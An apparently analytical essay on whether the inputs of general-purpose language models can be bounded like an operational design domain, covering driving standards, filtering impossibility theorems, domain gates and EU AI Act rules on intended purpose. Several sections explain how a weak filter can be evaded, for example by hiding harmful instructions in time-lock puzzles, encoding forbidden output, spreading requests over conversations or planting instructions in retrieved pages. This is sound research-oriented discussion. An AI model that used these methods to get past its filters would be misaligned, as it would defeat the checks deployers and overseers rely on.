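# Whether the Inputs of General-Purpose Language Models Can Be Bounded

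## What an operating domain is, and what it would mean for text

An operational design domain (ODD) is a written statement of the conditions in which the makers of an automated system intend it to work. The term comes from driving automation. A manufacturer might declare, for example, that its software can steer a car only on motorways in dry weather. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and software agents, has no obvious equivalent. A general-purpose model, meaning one that can do many tasks and wasn't built for any particular one, accepts any text it is given.

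Companies still build narrow applications on such models. A bank, for example, may offer an assistant for questions about accounts and cards. As the deployer, the bank would like to know in advance which requests the assistant will handle well and what will happen with the rest. An application's operating domain adapts the ODD idea and consists of the requests, users, data and tools the application is meant to handle. A request inside this domain is in-domain, and any other is out-of-domain. People disagree about whether anyone can state, check and enforce such a domain for text.

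### What the ODD does in driving

The standard definition of an operational design domain (ODD) comes from *J3016* (2021), a vocabulary for automated driving published by the engineering society SAE International. An ODD consists of the "operating conditions under which a given driving automation system", or one of its features, "is specifically designed to function". These can include limits on weather, geography or time of day, and the required presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. One of the standard's examples is a driverless vehicle designed to operate only within a particular military base, in daylight and at no more than 25 mph.

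Such a statement reduces what engineers have to test. The makers of the military-base vehicle don't need evidence that it can drive on motorways or at night. The *OpenODD Concept Paper* from ASAM, an association that writes data standards for the car industry, treats the scenarios a vehicle may meet as a function of its ODD, so engineers start from the ODD when choosing tests.

The statement also ties evidence to conditions, so a good test result in light rain is evidence about how the system performs in light rain. ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), an international standard on how to write an ODD, therefore counts the definition as an essential part of the safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Guidance from the University of York adds that developers who cannot show enough safety within the conditions they chose may have to restrict those conditions further.

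Finally, a monitor can use the ODD to determine when to stop. The vehicle compares the conditions around it with those in the ODD. If it is about to leave the ODD, the ISO standard allows it to ask a human to take over, switch to a mode with reduced performance, or move to what SAE International calls a minimal risk condition, which is a stable stop. The comparison can be fine-grained. ISO's examples are a system that can handle rain only below 2.5 mm an hour, a speed limit that falls from 70 to 40 km/h when rain starts, and a boundary that allows heavy rain for up to two minutes.

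Regulators have begun to rely on operating domains. In June 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that the draft required manufacturers to describe the operational design domain (ODD), including its geographic limits, road types, weather, lighting and surrounding traffic.

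At Level 5, the top of the scale of driving automation, the ISO standard describes the ODD as unlimited because the vehicle can operate everywhere. An unlimited ODD excludes nothing from testing, and the vehicle can never leave it, so a monitor has no exit to detect. A general-purpose model that a company offers for any purpose is in much the same position.

### What a language model reads

Everything the model reads before it answers is its context. In a typical application the context has five parts:

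- the system prompt, which holds the deployer's standing instructions and comes ahead of the user's messages;
- the user's messages;
- the history of the conversation, including the model's own earlier answers;
- retrieved documents, which the application fetches from a company's files or from the web because they look relevant;
- tool outputs, meaning whatever comes back when the model runs a search, queries a database or calls another program.

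The bank fully controls only the system prompt. Customers write the messages, and strangers may have written the web pages. The model receives all of this text as one sequence of tokens, which are words and fragments of words.

It is tempting to conclude that nobody could bound such an input because there is too much of it. Take a context of 100,000 tokens, with each token drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000. The number of possible contexts is

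(10^5)^100,000 = 10^500,000.

No test programme will ever cover more than a vanishing part of that. But consider what a car's camera delivers. A single frame of 1920 by 1080 pixels, at 24 bits a pixel, holds 49,766,400 bits, and the number of possible frames is

2^49,766,400 ≈ 10^15,000,000.

The exponent for a single camera frame is thirty times larger. A context would need about three million tokens to have as many possible values as one frame, and a car processes many frames a second, often from several cameras. Engineers still write ODDs for cars, so the size of the input space cannot be what prevents them from writing one for text.

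Developers of automated cars can bound the inputs because they write ODDs over the conditions in the world that give rise to images, not over pixels. "No heavy rain" excludes a vast number of images without listing any of them. The car can also check these conditions without the camera, using a rain sensor, satellite positioning, a clock or a weather service. The useful question about language models is whether text arises from conditions that can be specified and checked in a similar way.

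A bank that deploys a language model can tell which customer is logged in, which tools it has connected, where a retrieved document came from and how long a message is, all without interpreting the text. Subject and purpose, which are usually what a deployer most wants to restrict, are harder to check. To decide whether a message is "about the customer's own account", a person or program has to read it and judge, and the writer may have chosen the words to mislead that judgment. A car's sensors don't face this problem with rain, because nobody arranges the rain to fool them.

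However, *ODD-diLLMma* (Hildebrandt, Woodlief and Elbaum) examined the public ODD descriptions of ten commercial driving systems and found them loose and inconsistent. One company excluded "rain" and another "heavy rain". A third, Tesla, excluded "heavy rain" for most of its features and "rain" for one. Several descriptions excluded "sharp" curves without giving a radius. When the researchers sorted 1,500 road images by the eleven conditions in one system's ODD, they disagreed often enough that they had to agree on rules and go through all the images again. One image, of a hiking trail, broke none of the written conditions, although the system was clearly never meant to drive there.

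These descriptions were for car owners, and the engineers may have stricter ones. Even so, some vagueness at the edge of the domain has been tolerable in driving, and a boundary for text doesn't have to be perfectly sharp to be useful.

### Four tests for a boundary

Practice in driving suggests that a deployer should be able to state any proposed boundary for a language-model application, check it at run time, tie it to evidence of performance, and enforce it.

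A boundary is statable if two people who read it would sort nearly all requests the same way. ISO asks for objective boundaries for this reason, and lets developers add sub-conditions where a broad term is too coarse. For the bank's assistant, "questions about our products" leaves open whether the assistant may compare the bank's mortgage with a rival's or explain how inflation affects savings. A definition can also fail when every line of it is clear, as in the hiking trail example, because nobody thought to write the missing condition.

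An operating domain is checkable at run time if the system can tell whether the current request lies inside it. Many clearly stated domains fail this test. "Only for customers who are asking on their own behalf" is easy to understand, but a customer and the customer's nephew may type identical messages into the same account.

A useful boundary is also tied to evidence, meaning that the deployer has tested the application inside it and found that it works. This requirement is the easiest to forget. A bank could restrict its assistant to messages with an even number of words. That boundary is easy to state, and software could enforce it perfectly, but it would be worthless because the assistant is no more reliable on those messages than on others. ISO calls for tests inside, outside and across the boundary, including tests that the system does not activate when someone tries to switch it on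 outside its ODD.

A boundary is enforceable if crossing it has a consequence that the user cannot persuade the system to waive. Enforcement requires a component that acts on the result of the check and withstands attempts to bypass it. For text, this could be a domain gate, which decides whether a request is in-domain before the model answers and can stop it from answering. A system prompt instruction to discuss only banking states the boundary, but enforces it only as far as the model obeys.

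Stopping is usually easier for a chatbot than for a car. A car at speed can't just stop driving, so the standards cover handing over control and stopping safely at length. A chatbot can decline to answer, which is usually safe enough, though it may also refuse requests that are in-domain, a problem called over-refusal. An agent is more like the car if the check fires after it has moved half of a customer's money, because stopping partway may be unsafe.

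### Four domains that come apart

People who argue about boundaries often misunderstand each other because "the domain" can mean any of four things. The declared domain is what the deployer has written down. The enforced domain is the set of requests the application lets through. The domain of good performance is the set of inputs on which the system performs well enough, whether or not anyone has tested it on them. The training distribution is the range of data the model learned from.

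A component's declared domain, the conditions in which it is used and the region with adequate training data can all differ. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical machine-learning component for use during take-off. Its specification covers speeds from zero to Mach 0.4 and altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 on take-off, so if the airline flies them, the component will be used at speeds up to, say, Mach 0.5. The developers have too few records of take-offs below sea level to train on, so they restrict the learned model inside the component to altitudes of zero and above. Outside the model, the component therefore needs a domain gate to catch inputs that the model should not process.

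Hildebrandt and colleagues compared images from two datasets released by comma.ai, the company behind the driver-assistance software openpilot, with openpilot's own ODD. Of the images they sampled, 46.4% in one dataset and 42.4% in the other lay outside the ODD. Those shares overstate the mismatch in the full datasets, because half of each sample consisted of images on which openpilot seemed to fail, and such images are much rarer overall.

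The researchers counted an image as a pass if three versions of openpilot chose steering angles within one degree of each other, and as a failure if any two differed by more than 45 degrees. Of the failures, 30.8% and 26.4% lay inside the ODD, while 23.6% and 11.2% of the passes lay outside it. Agreement between versions is only a proxy for correct steering, since all three can make the same mistake. But a disagreement of more than 45 degrees means that at least one version was badly wrong, and some of these disagreements occurred on roads where the software should have worked according to its declared ODD.

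The gaps are different for a general-purpose model, which has learned from text on almost every subject. If nothing stops it, the bank's assistant will probably write a decent poem about autumn, even though the request is out-of-domain. A question about a fee that the bank introduced last week is in-domain, but the answer is not in the training data, so the assistant may get it wrong unless it retrieves the right document. An input is called out-of-distribution when it is statistically unlike some reference set of data. Whether a request is out-of-distribution does not determine whether it is out-of-domain.

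This changes the boundary's purpose. In driving, a manufacturer mostly excludes conditions because the system cannot handle them. The bank may exclude poems because it has not tested them, does not want to pay for them, or does not want its name on them. It may exclude tax advice because a fluent answer could be wrong in ways the customer will not notice. The boundary is also harder to enforce when the model is competent outside the declared domain, since the model will often comply with out-of-domain requests that are not blocked.

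### The four views

Opinion on whether all this can work for text divides roughly into four camps.

- Some hold that no meaningful boundary exists for a model that accepts any text, because the same words can serve endless purposes and any list of permitted requests will be either too loose or too tight.
- Others say the question is wrong for a model and right for an application: the bank's assistant can have an operating domain even if the model underneath has none, much as one car can have separate ODDs for parking and for motorway driving.
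- A more technical camp expects that developers can train a gate to recognise in-domain requests from examples, and enforce the boundary at the input without anyone writing a complete definition.
- The remaining camp would stop trying to police what goes in, and would bound what comes out: the answers the application may give and the actions it may take.

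## The view that no meaningful boundary exists

The driverless vehicle on its military base has one job, and its makers can list the conditions in which it does that job. A general-purpose model has no single job. People who doubt that anyone can draw a meaningful boundary around its inputs start from that difference, and their case runs as follows:

1. The model can do tasks that nobody listed when they built or deployed it.
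2. Users choose the task, simply by typing it.
3. Users can pose any task inside any subject.
4. So a list of permitted inputs is either empty of content, because it admits everything, or wrong, because it admits requests the deployer meant to exclude and refuses requests the deployer meant to serve.

The bank's assistant shows how the last line is supposed to follow. If the bank permits "any lawful request", it excludes almost nothing. If it permits only "questions about accounts and cards", a customer can still ask for a sonnet about her overdraft. A gate that applies that wording literally may also reject "My husband died last week and I don't know what to do first", which mentions no account or card but which the bank certainly wants to answer.

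The argument draws on several lines of research, and some of the researchers would reject its conclusion.

### Testing a model that does everything

The first premise matters because a boundary has to be tied to evidence. A company that declares its model fit for any text needs evidence that covers any text. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argued in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* that no benchmark (a fixed set of test data with a way of scoring it) can supply that evidence. Their title comes from a Sesame Street picture book in which Grover visits a museum that claims to hold everything in the world, opens a door marked "Everything Else", and finds himself outside.

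Raji and colleagues think that "general" benchmarks are built like the museum. GLUE, once a standard test of general language understanding, began with 30 proposals from an informal survey of its makers' colleagues. The makers dropped many of them for practical reasons such as licensing and awkward formats. That left eight or nine tasks, all in English, each asking the model to classify a sentence or a pair of sentences. The tasks were not drawn from a defined population of things people do with language, so a high score was evidence about those tasks but not about language use in general.

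GLUE has long been too easy for language models, but a bigger benchmark still couldn't sample from a complete list of tasks because no such list exists. A company could instead draw 10,000 user requests at random from last month's logs and measure how often the model answered well. This would be good evidence of how well the model handles those users' requests, but not of how well it will handle what a different set of users wants next year.

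More recent work locates the difficulty in the model's output. In *Responsible AI for General-Purpose Systems*, Patro, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) compare systems by their degree of freedom in output, which is the largest number of values that can vary independently in the output for a given input. This number is low and fixed for a classifier. For a summariser that only copies sentences from its source, it depends on the source's length. It has no fixed limit for a model that composes its own text, so such a model can do many tasks with little or no specific training, but it can also fail in ways that older systems could not. In one of their examples, a summary of two contestants' chances adds "as expected" and so introduces a judgment about their looks that the source didn't contain.

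Both papers support the first premise, but neither supports the conclusion. Raji and colleagues recommend that researchers use benchmarks for "concrete, well-scoped and contextualized tasks". Patro and colleagues want developers to model requirements separately for each application or domain. If nobody can test generality as a whole, the obvious response is to test something narrower, which requires a boundary.

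### Any task inside any subject

The second premise is true of any application with an open text box, but the deployer decides whether to offer one. A bank can instead offer buttons and forms that limit customers to the tasks it has listed.

The third premise is harder to get around. A list of permitted subjects doesn't restrict the task, as the sonnet about the overdraft shows. A user can even introduce a task that has no name, because a model can pick up a task from instructions or examples in its context, an ability called in-context learning. The bank can respond by listing tasks as well as subjects, such as explaining a fee or blocking a card. That excludes the sonnet, but not the schoolboy who rewrites his algebra homework as a question about compound interest on a savings account. A human clerk would probably answer him too, though, and the answer would cost the bank very little. Disguise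 matters much more when the hidden request could do serious harm.

The step to the fourth line also depends on an unstated assumption that a boundary must sort every request correctly to be worth having. In driving, though, manufacturers get some use out of phrases as vague as "heavy rain". Narrow models can have vague boundaries too. *Monotropic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposes language models trained on one narrow subject, such as Timoshenko beam analysis, a method in structural engineering. According to the paper, it's unclear where this subject ends and general structural mechanics begins, and a formal test of membership remains an open engineering problem. So a developer can't get a sharp boundary just by training a narrower model, and vagueness alone doesn't show that general-purpose models are any less boundable than narrow ones.

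Some engineers would reject this view outright. According to *From Self-Adaptation to Self-Evolution Leveraging the Operational Design Domain* (2023), all software has an operational design domain (ODD) because of how its makers designed it, even if nobody has written that domain down. The paper defines the ODD as the set of working points that satisfy the design conditions, where each point pairs an operating context with the utility the system delivers there. In its example, a network supports ten packets per second up to a given level of interference.

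A language model presumably has such a set too, since it works well enough in some contexts and badly in others. But a deployer cannot use a set that nobody knows how to describe. It is therefore more defensible to claim that nobody can state and check a boundary around the model's inputs than to claim that no boundary exists. Two groups of researchers have tried to prove something close to the claim that nobody can check such a boundary.

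### Forbidden meanings and undecidability

In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) ask whether a provider can detect text with a forbidden meaning. They separate rules about form, such as "contains none of these words", from rules about meaning, such as "doesn't explain how to commit a crime". Software can easily check rules about form, but their formal results concern rules about meaning.

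Proponents of this view begin with text that contains a computer program and apply a theorem that the mathematician Henry Rice published in 1953. Rice's theorem states that if some programs have a given property of input-output behaviour and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has that property. One such property is printing the word "refund" for at least one input.

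Suppose an algorithm could determine whether any given program ever prints "refund". Someone could then take any program A and write a second program that runs A, discards its output, and then prints "refund". The second program prints "refund" if and only if A finishes, so the algorithm would also determine whether A finishes. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can do that for every program.

Users can send programs to a language model and ask it to write them, so Glukhov and colleagues conclude that no filter on inputs or outputs can reliably detect every program with a forbidden behaviour. They concede that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real systems, which have limited memory and text length. They still expect the problem to be hard in practice, and cite antivirus software, which has to detect programs written specifically to evade it.

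Their second theorem is meant for texts of limited length, and makes three assumptions:

- The model can apply any transformation that the user describes, such as an encryption, to its own output.
- If a text is forbidden, a transformed version of it is also forbidden whenever the recipient can reverse the transformation.
- The provider doesn't know which transformations the recipient can reverse.

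According to the theorem, the provider must either permit every output up to n tokens long or forbid them all.

For the proof, suppose that the provider permits some texts and forbids others, and pick one of each. Some reversible transformation turns the forbidden text into the permitted one. The recipient may know how to reverse it, so by the second assumption the permitted text is also forbidden. The same argument applies to every other permitted text.

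The argument depends mostly on the second assumption. Under that assumption, "Your card will arrive on Tuesday" is a forbidden sentence, because two people could have agreed that it stands for something terrible. Every letter that a human bank clerk sends fails the same standard. The assumption suits some boundaries better than others. If the bank wants to keep one customer's data from another, an encoded leak is as bad as a plain one. But a poem that only one customer can decode hardly matters if the bank excludes poems because it doesn't want its name on them.

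The theorem also covers only outputs. The paper offers no equivalent for inputs, and says the theorem doesn't apply to a mechanism that examines the request and the answer together. The first assumption was doubtful in 2023 because, as the paper noted, models often made arithmetic mistakes. In the paper's view, tools that let a model run code would make up for this.

Glukhov and colleagues also argue that permitted pieces can combine into a forbidden whole. A user can ask for several harmless things in separate conversations and assemble them afterwards. A gate that checks each conversation separately has no access to the plan. They note that Isaac Asimov used the same idea in his robot fiction, where robots forbidden to harm people each carry out an innocent step, and the steps together poison someone. The argument applies to rules about form as well as meaning.

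In the worst case, two permitted answers are enough to leak any text, because each answer can carry one bit. But a text of 1,000 characters at eight bits each would take 8,000 exchanges, which a bank could notice or limit.

Ordinary composition is faster, but the user has to know how the pieces fit together. Glukhov and colleagues point out that a model that outputs single letters has supplied the pieces of every forbidden text, but only someone who already knows the text can put them in order. They add that this protection may fail when the model's outputs go to a tool, since the tool may assemble the pieces.

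### Filters weaker than the model

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved a result about inputs. They consider a filter that reads each prompt, the text a user sends, and blocks any that would lead the model to produce something harmful. Their main theorem makes the following assumptions:

- The filter has much less computing time than the model.
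- The filter's developers can query the model while training the filter, but the filter has no access to the model's internals when in use.
- Innocent users send a wide variety of prompts.
- The filter must let nearly all innocent prompts through.
- Time-lock puzzles exist. These are cryptographic puzzles that someone can create quickly but nobody else can solve without a set amount of computation, however many machines they run in parallel.

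Under these assumptions, for any source of innocent prompts, there is a model and a source of harmful prompts that work on that model and that no filter of this kind can distinguish from the innocent ones.

The proof relies on the filter having less computing time than the model. An attacker hides a harmful instruction behind a puzzle and disguises the result as an ordinary prompt. The model has enough time to solve the puzzle, but the filter does not, so it cannot distinguish the prompt from an innocent one. Blocking such prompts would therefore mean blocking innocent ones as well.

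Ball and colleagues also prove versions for much stronger filters, but these require the model and the attacker to cooperate through a cryptographic key. Another theorem covers output filters, including those with more computing time than the model. It applies when the harm becomes apparent only through a still longer computation, such as someone carrying out a plan in the world.

The theorem shows that someone could build a model that no weak filter can protect. That model is a wrapper around an honest one, and its builder has designed it to look for hidden instructions and follow them. Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Lecture 18*, their notes on a lecture that Gluch gave at MIT, stress that the theorem doesn't show that attackers can break any particular model already in use.

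The conference version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), answers that an outside body may have to impose a filter without seeing inside the model. Such a filter should work for every model, so one counterexample is enough to show that it fails. In the earlier version, Ball and colleagues add that cryptographers have often seen contrived weaknesses turn into real attacks. They cite the 2016 theft of more than $60 million through a flaw in contracts on the Ethereum blockchain. These are good replies for a regulator that has to vouch for models it cannot inspect, but they are less convincing for a bank with good reason to trust its supplier.

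The size of the gap between the model's computation and the filter's also matters. In Marinov and Fitzgerald's formal statement, the model takes about t steps and the filter takes far fewer than t^ε, where ε is some constant between 0 and 1. If t is 10^12 and ε is 1/2, the filter takes fewer than 10^6 steps, so the model takes at least a million times as many.

Ball and colleagues support their claim that filters are weaker than the models they protect by noting that leading models are significantly larger than Llama Guard 4, a filter model from Meta with about 12 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). But even a filter a hundred times smaller than its model is not a million times weaker. Whether the theorem applies to such filters depends on ε and on how much longer the model may run than the filter.

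A deployer could instead use a filter as strong as the model. Ball and colleagues object that someone would have to make sure the filter itself was safe, and Marinov and Fitzgerald add that anyone with such a filter could use it in place of the model. The theorem does not show that such a filter would fail, but attackers might find ways to fool it too.

The objection seems fairly weak for a domain gate. A bank could run the same model twice, once to judge whether the request is in-domain and once to answer it. The first run can only admit or refuse the request, so a mistake there can do less damage than a mistake in free text. The bank would pay for the extra computation.

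### A gate that refuses when in doubt

Although undecidability means that no gate can be right about every text, a gate can still admit the texts it can classify and refuse the rest. Many compilers work this way, rejecting any program that they cannot show to be free of certain errors, including some programs that would have run correctly. Programmers rely on these compilers even though Rice's theorem applies to the programs they check.

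Engineers face a similar choice when they write an ODD. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (2025) distinguishes a permissive definition, which includes everything it doesn't explicitly exclude, from a restrictive one, which includes only what it specifies. The paper sets aside the permissive definition. For text, the counterparts are a denylist gate, which blocks only named subjects, and an allowlist gate, which admits only named subjects. The first premise is a serious problem for a denylist gate because nobody can name every task to exclude. It matters much less for an allowlist gate, whose author needs to know what the application is for but not everything else the model can do.

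Glukhov and colleagues describe an extreme allowlist. The provider writes a fixed set of templates, such as a request to schedule a meeting with certain people on a certain date. Software matches each message to a template and separately stores the text that fills the blanks. People can check every template in advance, and an encrypted text has almost no chance of matching one by accident. This check doesn't cover what users put in the blanks, so the provider still has to control where that text goes.

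Another result is a mathematical guarantee for a classifier that may abstain, which Marinov and Fitzgerald credit to Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues. For a chosen failure rate δ, the classifier should abstain on at most a share δ of honest inputs. On adversarial inputs, it should, with probability at least 1 − δ, either answer correctly or abstain. The method searches for two rules that fit all the training examples but classify the new input differently, and abstains if it finds them. If every rule that fits the examples classifies the input the same way, that classification is correct, because the true rule is one of them.

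The guarantee depends on the true rule belonging to a known family of limited complexity, and it is far from clear which family contains the rule for "about the customer's own account". If the developers choose too narrow a family, the true rule may lie outside it, and the guarantee would no longer hold. If they choose a very broad one, then for almost any new message, two rules in the family will disagree, and the gate will refuse nearly all messages.

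The theorem about weak filters still applies even if the gate refuses doubtful prompts, because the disguised prompts in the proof look just like ordinary ones. To avoid this result, the bank would have to make one of the theorem's assumptions false. It could give the gate more computing time, accept so few different messages (as with templates) that nothing can be hidden in them, or make sure that its model doesn't act on hidden instructions.

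Both groups of researchers are concerned with people who hide what they mean, for example by encrypting a request or spreading it over several conversations. The theorems give no reason to think that a gate will miss an undisguised request, such as one asking the bank's assistant for a lasagne recipe. Experiments are needed to measure how often real gates fail against disguised requests. A deployer with well-behaved users may still face hidden meanings, because a stranger can plant instructions in a web page that the application retrieves.

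The first and third premises therefore hold. The model can do unlisted tasks, and a list of subjects will not exclude them. The second premise holds only where the deployer lets users type freely. The conclusion holds for a model offered for any purpose, and for any boundary that must classify every message correctly, including those from a determined adversary. It doesn't follow for a narrow application whose deployer is willing to refuse some legitimate requests.

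### The cost of refusing too much

Holders of the view can answer that this willingness sacrifices the usefulness the deployer paid for. Ball and colleagues exclude a filter that rejects everything, since it would be perfectly safe but useless. Glukhov and colleagues observe that a provider using fixed input templates and deterministic answers could replace the model with a lookup table, which would be "far less useful". Patro and colleagues reject what they call naive reductions, in which developers restrict a general system to the rigid limits of an older, task-specific one.

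*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024) supports this view by proving that any defence that limits how much forbidden information a model's answers leak must also make the model less useful. The proof concerns questions that can serve good or bad purposes, and users who infer forbidden knowledge from a series of apparently safe answers.

The loss can be large even when the gate is fairly accurate. Suppose the bank's assistant receives 100,000 messages a day, of which 95,000 are in-domain. If the gate wrongly refuses 4% of those, it turns away 3,800 legitimate messages a day to stop at most 5,000 stray requests, most of them harmless. The wrongful refusals probably won't fall evenly either, because customers who are upset or don't know the bank's vocabulary are more likely to write messages the gate cannot classify, as the widow did. The bank might reasonably accept these refusals to keep strangers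 from moving money, but not to keep out requests for sonnets.

But a proof that some trade-off exists doesn't establish how large it is. People who ask a bank's assistant about a charge have no use for most of what a general-purpose model can do, so they lose nothing when the assistant refuses to do it. The objection to a boundary is much stronger when a company sells an assistant for every purpose, because almost any refusal then withholds something a customer paid for.

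## The view that the domain belongs to each application

People who hold this view accept that a model offered for any purpose has no useful boundary, but they would draw one around each application instead. Examples of applications are a bank's assistant, a program that sorts job applications and a tool that summarises medical notes. Someone can write down what each of these is for and test it for that. They generalise from cases like a bank whose customers ask about charges and cards, which can give up most of what a general-purpose model does and lose very little.

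### Why risk depends on the application

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) starts from how safety engineers measure risk. A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, and its risk is its likelihood multiplied by the severity of the harm. Neither number is of much use until someone specifies what the system is for.

Suppose a model gets a date wrong in one answer out of 200. In the bank's assistant, a wrong date might send a customer to a closed branch, at a cost of perhaps €10, so the expected loss is 5 cents per answer. In an assistant that tells patients when to stop taking a blood thinner before surgery, a wrong date might cost €50,000 on average, so the expected loss is €250 per answer. The risk is 5,000 times greater, although the model and error rate are the same. In practice, the error rate would differ too, because patients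 and bank customers ask different questions.

To assess the risk of the model itself, someone would have to repeat this for every possible application. Khlaaf calls that "intractable" and blames the lack of an operational design domain (ODD). In aviation, she notes, regulators approve a particular aircraft design against specific airworthiness requirements, and nobody certifies a "generic" vehicle for every domain. She thinks that insisting evaluators first work out how to test a general model on all conceivable tasks would go against established safety practice. Instead, she thinks a company that deploys one model in many domains should assess the risk of each intended use, based on an ODD that covers, among other things, the application and its users.

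The comparison with aviation is imperfect because regulators also certify engines separately from aircraft. One type of engine can power several aircraft, so regulators can assess a component before knowing exactly where it will be used. But an engine has one function, and its certificate includes operating limits. A supplier of language models can provide useful evidence about its model, such as how often the model's answers on a given test contain made-up facts, without being able to state such limits.

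An aircraft certificate also covers a fixed design. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, points out that suppliers release new versions of their models, while deployers edit prompts and update the documents that an application retrieves. Each change can alter the application's behaviour even if the deployer hasn't touched the surrounding code. A bank that tested its assistant in March may therefore no longer be running the system it tested. It has to repeat at least some of the tests after each change to keep the boundary supported by evidence.

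A deployer who assesses each application still needs to understand the underlying model. In *Trail of Bits's Response to NTIA AI Accountability RFC*, submitted to the US telecommunications agency NTIA, Khlaaf says that engineers need to know what a system can do and how it fails before they can assess its risks, and that nobody yet fully understands this for language models. She recommends measuring capabilities first, with tests designed for the application.

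Khlaaf also warns against assuming that a system is safe because it does what its makers intended. In safety engineering, the intended behavior can itself be harmful. For example, a bank might build an assistant to sell loans, and it might sell them very effectively, even to people who can't repay them. Those conversations would all be in-domain. Engineers can use the declared domain to decide where to look for hazards, but they still have to check for hazards within it.

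### Permitted inputs and a cake recipe

Mock, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) at Fraunhofer IAIS, a German institute for applied AI research, reached much the same conclusion in *Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models*. They use "foundation model" for a model trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. They consider it "practically impossible" to describe such a model's possible inputs systematically, in the way an ODD does for a car.

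They argue that developers can't prove mathematically that an AI application is trustworthy, so they have to make a sufficient case from test results and other findings. No collection of findings is sufficient for an open-ended number of tasks. Developers also have to trade accuracy against fairness or data protection, and they can't decide how much of one to give up for another until they know the application's purpose. Even a fully specified task doesn't determine the risk. Software that recognises people in camera images might switch on a porch light or help to run a driverless train, and missing a person is far more dangerous on the railway.

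Mock and colleagues compare this to ordinary programming. A team that lets a model write some of its code has no reason to discard its tests. The tests are based on the program's specification, so they work equally well whether a person or a model wrote the code. Similarly, a deployer can test an application built on a general-purpose model without determining what else the model can do.

For this to work, the developers have to specify the target function, meaning what the application should produce for each permitted input, and the permitted input range, which Mock and colleagues equate with the ODD. They give the example of an assistant that helps customers troubleshoot an internet connection. A cake recipe sent to that assistant is outside the permitted range.

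Their most precise example comes from earlier research on language models. The model reads a text that describes a coin being flipped and has to say whether heads or tails ends up on top. The permitted inputs are texts with at most two flips. Software could check that limit by counting the flips, at least if the texts follow a fixed pattern, and developers could test the model thoroughly on both sides of it.

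Few real applications have such a clear boundary. The cake recipe is easy to exclude, but a customer of the internet company might write "my television says no signal". Whether that is in-domain depends on whether the television gets its pictures through the internet connection, which the customer may not know. The assistant might have to ask a question before anyone could tell whether the message was in-domain.

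Mock and colleagues describe the recipe as an input on which the application cannot function, like a photograph taken in complete darkness and sent to a person detector. This is true of the photograph, which contains no information about people. But a general-purpose model behind the assistant could probably help with the recipe, just as the bank's assistant could write a poem. The internet company's boundary is therefore a declaration of purpose, and the law has its own rules for such declarations.

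### Intended purpose in European law

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, treats models and applications separately. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) explains that the Act regulates AI systems based on the risks they pose and general-purpose models based on their capabilities.

The EU AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be integrated into a variety of downstream systems. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the provider of such a model must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. These duties apply regardless of how customers use the model.

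The much heavier duties for "high-risk" systems depend mainly on intended purpose, which is the use the provider intends, including the specific context and conditions of use, as described in its instructions, sales material, statements and technical documentation. This definition is close to that of an ODD, except that advertisements count as well as engineering documents. The European Commission's official overview, *AI Act*, lists CV sorting and credit scoring among the high-risk uses. An assistant that explains bank fees would not normally be high-risk, but it probably would be if the bank intended it to judge who is creditworthy.

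The provider has to make this assessment before the system goes on the market. According to Mondaq's legal commentary *EU AI Act*, a system can be high-risk even if nobody has used it that way yet. Having a clerk approve every decision doesn't change the classification. A provider also can't avoid the classification by splitting a CV sorter into several harmless-looking components, because the Commission's draft guidance assesses systems together if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person. The same applies to software agents that coordinate their actions.

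The Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use that departs from the intended purpose but may result from human behaviour, or interaction with other systems, that the provider could reasonably foresee. The provider of a high-risk system has to assess the risks of such misuse as well as those of normal use. A provider of software that ranks job applicants, for example, might have to consider managers who use the ranking to decide whom to dismiss. Engineers follow a similar principle when they test a car on both sides of its ODD boundary.

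The rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet, because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices and lifts. According to Legal 500, a high-risk system already on the market by the relevant date generally comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The duties for providers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine those providers since August 2026.

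### Can a provider exclude high-risk uses?

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) say that a company selling a general-purpose assistant can't avoid the high-risk rules by writing, for example, "Customers must not use this product for recruitment" in its terms of service if its examples, marketing or general presentation promote that use. Any limits have to be clear, concrete and consistent across all the provider's materials.

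Under the draft, if a provider presents its system as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently limit its uses or exclude high-risk ones, the Commission will treat the intended purpose as including high-risk uses. This applies particularly where the system's capabilities make those uses feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Intended purpose therefore depends partly on what the system can do, even though the definition refers only to what the provider intends and says.

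A provider can still exclude high-risk uses under the draft, but only if it does not advertise them. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads the text as creating a presumption that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes, and thinks providers may find that presumption hard to rebut. Many providers mention recruitment, legal research or public-sector decisions in their marketing.

The Commission in effect reads a vague statement of purpose as including every use it doesn't exclude, and makes the provider responsible for those uses. This seems sensible, because a provider that doesn't specify a domain has to meet the requirements for the riskiest plausible uses of its product, which should encourage narrower descriptions.

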